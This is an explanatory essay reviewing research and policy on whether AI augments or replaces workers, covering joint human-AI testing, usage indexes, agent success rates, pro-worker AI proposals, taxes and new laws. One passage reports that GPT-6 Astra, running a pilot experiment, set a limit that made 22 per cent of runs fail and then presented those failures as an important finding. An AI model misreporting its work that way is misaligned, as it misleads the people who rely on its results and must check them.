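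Nearly all these tests compare a model working alone with a person working alone, much as Turing's did. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to test people and AI together as well. These tests would measure the quality and speed of the joint work, the effects on the person (including how much they learn and whether they feel in control), and how well the person and the AI communicate and recover from mistakes. Because such tests are slow and expensive, Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing: cheap tests of the model alone for basic screening, tests with simulated users for trying out designs, and tests with real people for models that are nearly ready for release. They admit that simulated users probably underrepresent tiredness, emotion and human bias.

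A recent trial shows that testing with real people is practical, at least on a small scale. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

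A joint score can rise even as the person becomes less important. Suppose a person alone scores 50, a model alone scores 70 and the two together score 80. With the next model, which scores 90 alone, they score 92. The joint score has risen 12 points, but what the person adds has fallen from 10 points to 2. Kulveit and colleagues partly recognize this, since they ask whether the team achieves what neither member could alone. But a developer could improve that measure by making the model worse on its own, and few would want to sell such a model. Joint benchmarks would probably produce AI that is easier to work with, but they would not give an employer a reason to keep the person once the person added only 2 points.

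### The product and the employer

Most workers use a model through a product, which may come from a different company than the model. The product's designers can decide whether the AI writes for the user or comments on the user's own writing. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Chen and Chan that compared the two on creative work. AI feedback brought non-experts' work closer to the quality of experts' work. When the AI wrote the first draft, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to it.

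A design can also remove one obstacle that keeps workers from doing the rest of their job well. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a Chinese delivery platform whose couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings. Couriers with impaired hearing got more bad reviews and completed fewer orders. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that handled these calls by turning their typed messages into speech and customers' speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers, who tended to have more experience, then outperformed the others.

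Employers can, however, change the purpose of most products later. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their work orders. It was developed by a start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. The app might suggest a product for a grease stain and show a video of how to use it, and it uses a camera to check that the cleaner has finished the job properly. Amazon uses the other app, Amazon Flex, to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is much the same, and write that the difference "is intention rather than technology."

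This is a guess by outsiders, and nobody has compared the pay or working lives of the two groups. But it is plausible, because an app that can confirm a floor is clean can also record who was slow to clean it. Acemoglu and colleagues say they don't know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Companion for surveillance. If they do, its designers' good intentions will not protect the cleaners. Mill owners in Lancashire and New England likewise used much the same spinning mule in very different ways.

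Employers also decide what to do with the time that AI saves. The US patent office gave its examiners a search tool that finds related inventions in seconds instead of hours. Examiners could spend the extra time studying each application more thoroughly, which would make their judgement more valuable, or the office could use the same software to process as many applications with fewer examiners.

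### What people use AI for

The best-known attempt to measure how people use AI at work is the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers Anthropic's own model, Claude. Anthropic has Claude sort samples of conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation: the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or mostly just reports errors back until the task works. The other three count as augmentation: the user refines something together with Claude, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check finished work. Kulveit and colleagues report that augmentation made up 52 per cent in a 2026 edition, up from 47 per cent in 2025.

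This is not necessarily good news for workers, because the index classifies conversations rather than jobs. If a business owner spends an hour improving a translation with Claude, the index counts it as augmentation, even though a translator may have lost the work. It counts a translator handing her invoices to Claude as automation, even if she does so to take on more clients. The figure also describes people who chat with Claude, not businesses that have connected it to their own software. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic analysed those businesses separately and classified 77 per cent of their use as automation. Employers who build AI into their operations seem to want to use it differently from employees who chat with it.

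*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is stronger evidence about augmentation because it follows the same customer-support agents before and after they received an AI tool. Their productivity rose 15 per cent. The tool, built on an early model from the GPT-3 family, suggested replies during a chat, and agents could use or ignore them. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. When the tool stopped working, agents who had used it were still faster than before, so they had apparently learned from it.

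The tool was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, whom the firm did not pay extra for this. It passed their skill on to novices, which made that skill less scarce. Agents also stayed in charge only because the design required a person to send each reply. With a good enough model, the firm could let the software send them.

### Young workers

Employers may be hiring fewer beginners, even if AI helps them most. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used payroll records and the Anthropic index and found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks,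 with no similar decline where they mostly used it to augment their work. This is some of the best evidence that the way people use AI matters for jobs, though it has the same weaknesses as the index.

Both studies can be right. A tool that lets a beginner do as much as an experienced colleague also lets a firm manage with fewer beginners, and it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them. German manufacturers also tended to hire fewer people rather than dismiss workers when they installed robots.

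Evidence from other countries is less clear. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in the total number employed. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes, such as a weak economy. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and many technology firms cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Researchers who start a comparison in late 2022 can easily attribute some of the effects of these changes to AI.

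### Whether unreliable AI remains a collaborator

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs, because it is less predictable than ordinary software. This gives them a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. They argue that an automation tool has to be almost flawless, since nobody would tolerate a spreadsheet that made up numbers, while a tool that assists an expert can be useful even if it is often wrong, because the expert will notice the errors. Numerically controlled machine tools are a precedent, as they still needed someone to catch their mistakes.

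Recent tests confirm that AI still makes many mistakes. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call today's models "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others most people find simple. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also rated their own work above better work by people, so they could not yet be trusted to check it. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that, on a benchmark of projects that would take weeks, Fable 5 met every requirement in only 3 per cent of cases.

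An earlier round of Epoch's tests shows why a partly correct answer may not be enough. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements, which they counted as failure. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding, and someone who knew the subject had to catch the mistake.

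But an employer can save labour with AI that fails about half the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, finish research work without human help. By the figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose such a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt is no good, the researcher does the whole task by hand. With s as the agent's success rate, the researcher's average time per task is

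0.5 + (1 − s) × 3 hours

At 46 per cent this comes to 2.1 hours, so seven researchers can do what used to take ten. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, which by the same arithmetic would leave work for fewer than four. At writing the code that runs finished models for users, they succeeded only 25 per cent of the time and would save hardly anything. Delegation saves time whenever the success rate is higher than the time for checking divided by the time for doing the task, here one-sixth. (This leaves out the price of the agents, which is considerable. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices.)

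The argument from unreliability is therefore strongest where checking takes nearly as long as the work, or where one missed mistake could kill someone. That covers much of medicine and aircraft maintenance. The argument is much weaker for software and routine office work, where people can often quickly tell whether the result is usable.

It also depends on AI staying unreliable. OpenAI's figure of 46 per cent was 23 per cent in March, and for tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the models may not have improved by that much. At Epoch, the leading score also rose, from 65 per cent in October to 82 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of real freelance projects that AI completed as well as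 a paid professional rose from 2.5 per cent when the test began to 15.8 per cent for Fable 5, partly because of better software around the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such abilities are getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to know how long a given task will still need a person.

Hong and colleagues expect each task to pass to AI once a model can meet the full standard. This has already happened with a simple chart-making task at Epoch. It dropped the task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step. A worker may therefore find AI increasingly helpful with a task until, quite suddenly, nobody needs her to do it.

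### Augmentation as AI improves

Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model this progression for a single worker. In their model, AI needs supervision, which takes time the worker could have spent doing the job herself. She uses AI only if an hour of supervising it adds more to her output than an hour of her own work. Above this entry threshold, she uses AI for part of the day, and above a higher "all-in" threshold, she does nothing by hand.

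For example, take an analyst who drafts reports (d) and checks facts (c), and whose output is

√(d × c)

so that drafting is worth little without checking. In an hour she can do one unit of either. In an eight-hour day she does four of each, and her output is 4. Now suppose that each hour of supervising AI yields k units of work, four-fifths of it drafting and one-fifth checking. If k is below 1 she ignores the AI. If k is 2 she supervises it for six hours and forty minutes, spends the rest of the day checking facts by hand, and produces about 6.5. At 2.5 she stops working by hand and produces 8.

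Partial use, which is what most people mean by augmentation, lasts here only while k is between 1 and 2.5. The analyst still has work to do by hand because the AI is weak at checking facts, so a developer that fixed this weakness would shorten the stage. Developers can hardly avoid fixing it, because customers want a tool that can check facts.

When k is above 2.5, the analyst is still more productive than ever. At k = 5 she produces 16, four times what she produced alone. But Koren and colleagues leave employers out of the model. A firm with ten analysts would have to sell four times as many reports to need all ten, just as hand spinners needed a huge increase in demand for yarn. The model also assumes someone always has to supervise.

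AI research provides an early look at how employers may respond. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents.

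Something similar may be happening in universities. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examined 117,211 papers in the journal PLOS ONE that list what each author did. After ChatGPT appeared, fewer authors shared each task than expected from the earlier trend, and each author did a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in newly formed teams, and people who had worked together before carried on much as usual. The study compares periods and has no data on who used AI, so other changes in science could be responsible. But if AI is the cause, augmenting one scientist can mean that another is not invited to join the team.

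Expecting AI to do whole jobs soon can also discourage investment in tools that assist people. Acemoglu and colleagues, who doubt that AI will match people at everything any time soon, point out that a firm that expects it to has little reason to pay for years of work on such a tool. Workers who expect the same may be reluctant to spend months learning to use one.

New tasks could still make up for the ones that AI takes over. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that people remain central to developing AI. The company's staff are also doing more safety and alignment work, a relatively new kind of work that includes keeping AI systems under human control. EconoTimes reports that their contributions to it rose 77 per cent between January and September 2026. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff moving from other work and the aftermath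 of a security incident in July. Better AI seems to have created a need for more people to supervise it. Whether that need lasts will depend partly on whether AI becomes good and trustworthy enough to do the supervising.

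## Proposals to steer AI towards workers, and the objections

The three tools for aircraft mechanics come from the most prominent proposal for steering AI, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson published in February 2026. They argue that companies invest too little in pro-worker AI and that governments could correct this. Some critics think their definition of "pro-worker" contradicts itself, and several doubt that there is a market failure to correct.

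### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues start from expertise, the know-how that a task requires. Workers earn a good wage for it only if the task is valuable and few people can do it. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions. Guards need at most three days' training and earn around $40,000 a year, while controllers need years of it and earn about $145,000.

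New technology can change how useful a kind of expertise is, how scarce it is, or both. The table lists the five kinds of technology they distinguish.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
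| Automating | Cable-laying robot | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic cable | Up | Up |

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures the oxygen in the blood. Before it existed, one person drew the blood, another analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician can do all of this in seconds, which helps technicians but takes some work away from the others.

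Only the creation of new tasks counts as clearly pro-worker, because it alone has no losers. The tool that lets an untrained person repair aircraft is automation, and the mechanic's assistant is partly expertise-levelling. The spacecraft tool creates new tasks and threatens nobody for now, but the first people trained on it will become experienced workers, and a later version could bring in competitors for them too. Acemoglu and colleagues admit this and say it worries them less. Their own example of fibre-optic cable also had losers, since it replaced copper cable that other people had made a living from.

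### Scarce skills and common ones

The economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI. It is supposed to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill lowers the pay for it. Universal schooling likewise removed the premium that people who could read once earned, yet it is not considered anti-worker.

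Suppose 10 experts earn $50 an hour and 90 other workers earn $20, for a total of $2,300 an hour. A new tool lets 40 of the others do the experts' work. If pay for that work drops to $35, the experts lose 30 per cent but the total rises to $2,750. If it drops to $25, the 40 newcomers still gain but the total falls to $2,250. Whether the tool is good for workers depends on how far pay for the experts' work falls and on which workers one considers.

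This isn't quite a contradiction, because a skill can become both more common and better paid if demand for it grows fast enough. This happened to hand-loom weaving in the 1790s, when cheap yarn raised demand for weavers. But Gans is right that calling a design "pro-worker" hides a choice about which workers should gain, and that nobody can tell from the design which workers will.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that automation itself can help most workers. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, one that needs a rare skill and one that anybody can do. If AI takes over the first, people without the skill can do the job.

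For example, suppose 100 trained taxi drivers each produce $100 worth of rides a day and keep all of it, while 200 untrained people each earn $60 a day elsewhere. Navigation software then lets all 300 work as drivers. Splitting navigation from driving wastes a quarter of the output, but drivers can now spend the whole day driving, so each produces $150 worth of rides. After paying $60 for the software, each keeps $90. The trained drivers each earn $10 less than before and the untrained people $30 more, and total daily earnings rise from $22,000 to $27,000.

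The example's weak point is its assumption that passengers will buy all the rides at the old price, even though drivers now supply four and a half times as many. If the price fell by a fifth, each driver would take in $120 and keep $60 after paying for the software, so the newcomers would gain nothing and the trained drivers would lose $40. Falling prices cut hand-loom weavers' earnings in the same way after 1800.

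Real taxi drivers fall somewhere between these cases. London's drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorize the city's streets, and phone maps made that knowledge free. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose from 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, an increase of 170 per cent (they mistakenly give it as around 60 per cent). Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average. Acemoglu and colleagues don't count ride-hailing apps as pro-worker, though they acknowledge that the new drivers vastly outnumber the old ones and apparently preferred the work to their alternatives. If every worker counts equally, this example supports Agrawal and colleagues' view, at least until driverless cars take over the driving as well.

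### Whether the market is failing

Economists usually identify something the market has mispriced before they call for government intervention. Coal was a clear case because the people who burned it didn't pay for the pollution. Gans sees no similar mispricing in AI, and thinks the people proposing the paper's policies would have favored most of them anyway.

The paper offers some possible reasons for AI's focus on automation. Employers may automate wastefully to avoid paying workers rents, meaning wages above what they could earn elsewhere. Large AI firms already make their money by selling automation, and start-ups build what those firms might buy. Many AI researchers also see the highest goal of their field as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper describes as machines that exceed all human capabilities.

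The first of these is a real market failure, and there is reasonable American evidence for it, so Gans seems too dismissive. But it shows only that firms automate too much, not that useful pro-worker tools are going unbuilt. On that question, Acemoglu and colleagues admit that they have only anecdotes, and one of their own examples suggests that firms do build such tools. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, had its own commercial reasons to build an assistant that reportedly halves the time its engineers need to write maintenance reports.

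A blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that officials could choose well among inventions even if the market were failing. The post, *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), points to cash machines, which people expected to eliminate bank tellers. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and gave tellers other work. Teller jobs have declined since, as customers moved to banking by phone. This is a good argument against judging inventions one at a time, but a weaker one against policies that don't require judging them at all, such as lower taxes on wages.

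ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) rejects the goal. It argues that much of the growth in living standards came from doing old tasks with fewer people, and that many of the jobs in question are dull or painful. ITIF cites government figures showing that about 66 per cent of displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years were working again, and that most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before. The point about bad jobs is fair, since a definition based on expertise ignores whether anyone enjoys the work. The figures are less reassuring than ITIF suggests, because about a third of these workers had no job. ITIF also overstates its opponents' position. Acemoglu and colleagues say plainly that automation is often desirable, but that it has costs for the people it displaces.

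### When steering is worth the lost output

If the most productive technology is bad for workers, a government could still adopt it and compensate them. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz work out when it would be better to choose a different technology.

They first suppose that the government can move money between people at no cost. It should then pick whatever produces the most and share out the proceeds, so there is no reason to steer. Next they suppose that it can't move money at all, and that technology is its only means of affecting incomes. It should then keep adjusting the technology until

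sum over people of (weight on the person × value of an extra dollar to them × effect of the adjustment on their income) = 0

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, so the government should give up some output if this raises poor people's pay enough. Real governments fall between the two cases.

Suppose a steered technology produces $100, of which workers get $60 and owners get $40. A rival technology produces $110, but workers get $45 and owners get $65. If transfers are free, the rival can leave everyone better off, because owners can give workers $20, which leaves workers with $65 and owners with $45.

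Now suppose a share k of every dollar disappears on the way, through administration, tax avoidance and discouraged investment. To bring workers back to $60, owners must pay

15 ÷ (1 − k) dollars

The rival technology gives owners an extra $25, so they can afford to compensate workers as long as k, the share of the transfer that disappears, is below 40 per cent. Above that, no transfer can leave both groups as well off as the steered technology would. If transfers are impossible, steering costs owners $25 and gives workers $15, which is worth doing if a dollar matters at least 1.67 times as much to a worker as to an owner.

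Workers also have to believe that they will receive the transfer. If owners promise to pay $20 once the rival technology is in place, workers can expect to match their $60 only if the chance of payment is at least 75 per cent. The hand-loom weavers who petitioned for a minimum wage in 1808 had good reason to doubt such promises. But steering also needs political support, and a legislature that refuses to tax owners may be just as unwilling to steer technology against the owners' interests.

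The comparison changes as AI improves. Suppose the unsteered technology now produces $300 and pays workers only $20, while a steered one produces $110 and pays them $60. Owners receive $230 more from the unsteered technology, and workers need only $40 of that to be as well off as under steering, so transfers are better unless about 83 per cent of the money is lost in the transfer. In the 2026 version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering at first becomes more worthwhile as technology devalues labour, but past a certain point the best policy relies increasingly on redistribution. The case for pro-worker AI is therefore strongest if AI remains a moderately good substitute for people, because steering sacrifices too much output if AI becomes an excellent one.

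Their model also implies that if capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other, a government that wants higher wages should favour inventions that make machines more productive over ones that make workers more productive. Inventions that make workers more productive would make equipment scarce, and its owners would take the gain, as in Allen's model of Britain. A subsidy for tools that "help workers" could therefore lower wages.

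### Taxes on labour and machines

Acemoglu and colleagues want the tax system to treat hiring people and buying machines more equally. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that American taxes took 25.5 to 33.5 per cent of the return to labour. They took about 20 per cent of the return to equipment and software in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts.

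Taxing work more heavily than machines can make wasteful automation profitable. Suppose someone would do a task for $75 after tax, and taxes on work raise the employer's cost to $100. A machine does the same task for $90 with almost no tax. The employer saves $10 by buying the machine, but uses $90 worth of resources to replace work that someone would have done for $75.

By their estimates, the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. These rates would raise employment by 4 per cent and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. If they were politically impossible, a tax of about 10 per cent on automating tasks that people do well would raise employment by 1.1 per cent. Employers would then automate only where they saved more than the tax. Society would lose little output, because employers would stop automating only the tasks where machines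 were barely cheaper than workers.

Congress has since moved the other way. A law of 2025 permanently restored full "expensing", which lets a firm deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit at once. With a 21 per cent tax on profits, a $1,000 machine then saves the firm $210 in tax immediately. In effect, the government pays 21 per cent of the cost and later takes 21 per cent of the returns, which cancels the tax. Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) puts the resulting rate on new corporate equipment at 3.3 per cent, down from 10.8. The rate on off-the-shelf software fell from 20.2 to 1.8 per cent. Research has a rate of minus 47 per cent, meaning a large subsidy, whatever the research is for. (The two studies calculate rates differently, so these figures can't simply replace the earlier 5 per cent.)

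Training that is useful only at one firm is taxed at the same 1.8 per cent rate as software. The bias against labour therefore comes mainly from taxes on wages, and reformers who want to fix it should start there. Lower payroll taxes would also spare the tax office from deciding which machines count as automation, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, objects to taxing automation. It says the argument for such a tax ignores what people do after a machine frees them from a task, as when shop assistants no longer work at the checkout. The task model itself supports a related objection. In the model, even a mediocre machine eventually raises wages if capital is plentiful, so a tax that slowed investment would delay the increase.

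A modest tax may also do little. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 changes reduced the cost of using capital by 2.3 per cent and would raise investment by only 1.4 per cent, so reversing them would presumably have a similarly small effect. And if the price of the AI needed for a task halves every year, a 10 per cent tax would keep a person cheaper than the AI for only seven more weeks.

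### Purchasing, grants and prizes

Government has much more influence where it is the customer. Health care accounts for about 18 per cent of the American economy and education for about 6. Public insurance paid 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and governments pay for 92 per cent of schooling up to the age of 18. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that public bodies set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, buy tools that meet those goals, and pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI.

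They cite as an encouraging precedent the money Congress offered hospitals in 2009 to adopt electronic records, with penalties for those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from roughly 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. But many doctors came to hate the clerical work these systems created, which suggests that a government can get a technology adopted without ensuring that it suits the staff.

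Public purchasing still looks like the most practical way to steer AI. A hospital can test a tool with its own nurses before buying it, and it doesn't have to compete with foreign rivals. But public bodies also want to save money, and a school system short of funds may prefer software that lets it hire fewer teachers. Acemoglu and colleagues say only that schools using their proposed teaching aid "might ultimately want to hire more teachers".

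Research grants have less influence. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, while technology companies now spend hundreds of billions on data centres. Grants could still pay for work that companies neglect, such as research on why some combinations of people and AI do worse than either alone. Acemoglu and colleagues also propose prizes, which let officials set a target without choosing in advance which project to back. Gandhi's spinners' association offered a prize in 1929, but nobody won it. Acemoglu and colleagues also recommend more AI specialists in government, which all these measures would need.

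### Bargaining over AI

The clearest example of workers bargaining over AI is the agreement that ended the Hollywood screenwriters' strike in September 2023, after 148 days. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that writers had welcomed word processors because they saved time, but resisted AI because it threatens to reduce the value of their skill in writing stories.

The agreement allowed AI but limited how studios could use it. Studios may not treat AI as a writer, or use a machine-written draft as a reason to give the human writer less credit or pay. They must tell writers when any material they give them was generated by AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it. The agreement also set a minimum number of writers for many series.

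The writers' agreement changed what studios could gain by using AI models without altering the models themselves, much as the Lancashire price lists did for the self-acting mule. But the writers had an industry-wide union that could stop production, which few American workers have. The agreement also can't make studios commission more shows.

Acemoglu and colleagues would also strengthen workers' rights over the expertise that firms use to train AI. For example, the customer-support agents whose best conversations trained a tool for novices might deserve payment. Such rights would be hard to put into practice, because employers usually own what their staff produce, and one person's share of a model trained on millions of documents may be worth almost nothing.

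Two of their proposals aim to increase competition. Stricter antitrust enforcement might make it easier for start-ups to sell something other than automation, though their customers would still have the same reasons to want automation. Looser licensing would let nurses with AI do some of what doctors do now. The paper's own classification makes this expertise-levelling, which isn't clearly pro-worker, and Gans remarks that doctors would be unlikely to see it as help.

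### Transfers and ownership

Some economists would redistribute the income from AI rather than steer its design. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes some workers more productive and replaces others. Taxing the first group to compensate the second can leave everyone better off, but the tax rate has to keep rising as AI improves. Because some of the winners in this model are workers, taxing only AI companies could miss much of the gain.

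*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, robots and much else. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar has proposed a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The money would pay for work such as building homes and caring for children and old people if AI caused mass unemployment. The tax would raise revenue but wouldn't steer AI towards workers, because a translator who uses AI as an assistant would pay the same tax per token as a company that uses it to replace her.

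Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to give the public part ownership of the AI industry. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), it would take half the stock of the largest AI companies, once, and put it into a national fund. For every trillion dollars these companies are worth, the fund would own $500 billion, and paying out 4 per cent a year would give each of 340 million Americans about $59. That is very little, but it would grow automatically if AI profits came to dominate the economy, which is when people would need it most. The risk is that investors would expect the government to take stock again and would put their money elsewhere.

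### What governments have enacted

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Neither had Senator Mark Kelly's plan to help displaced workers through technology taxes, described in Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The 2025 tax law, which made machines cheaper, probably has the most direct effect of any federal measure on the choice between people and machines.

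California has done more. Its governor signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on an automated system's decision, and if they rely mainly on such a decision, a person must check it against other evidence. Employers required to give notice of mass layoffs must say whether AI substantially caused them. The other two laws restrict software that infers workers' emotions and ban most surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. The European Union has prohibited most emotion-reading AI at work since February 2025.

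These laws protect workers from some abuses but leave employers free to replace them. Other new Californian laws limit replacement. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that the state university can't replace its teaching staff with AI, public school employees must be human, and licensed health workers must make clinical decisions. These are mostly jobs that the state pays for or licenses, where it has the most control. The rules keep a person in the job but don't ensure that the AI she works with makes her skills more valuable.

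The rule on layoff notices may be more useful than it looks, because researchers have struggled to separate AI's effect on jobs from that of interest rates and a weak economy. Employers' own statements would give them a starting point, though these can be misleading, and the notices won't cover people a firm never hired.

### Competition between laboratories and countries

A developer that refused to sell automation would probably lose customers to one that sold it. ITIF similarly warns that a country which suppresses labour-saving technology will lose investment and jobs to others. This argument is most convincing for goods and services that people can buy from abroad, such as cars or call centres, and hardly applies to nursing, schools or cleaning. Germany's experience also counts against it, since works councils and strong unions did not stop the country from installing far more robots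 per worker than the United States.

Rules about how employers use AI are also harder to escape than rules about how companies build it. A Californian firm that downloads a Chinese model must still have a person check decisions to fire workers.

Leading laboratories have recently discussed a different kind of limit on AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made on 30 November. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

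Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

The proposal would limit AI's ability without steering it towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Most jobs don't require superhuman ability, so a model could stay under such a limit and still replace an accountant. A slower pace might give workers time to adjust and investors time to build complementary equipment, as it would have in Allen's model of Britain. But Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning. In that stage, developers mostly reward models for finishing tasks alone, so a badly chosen limit could push AI further towards automation.
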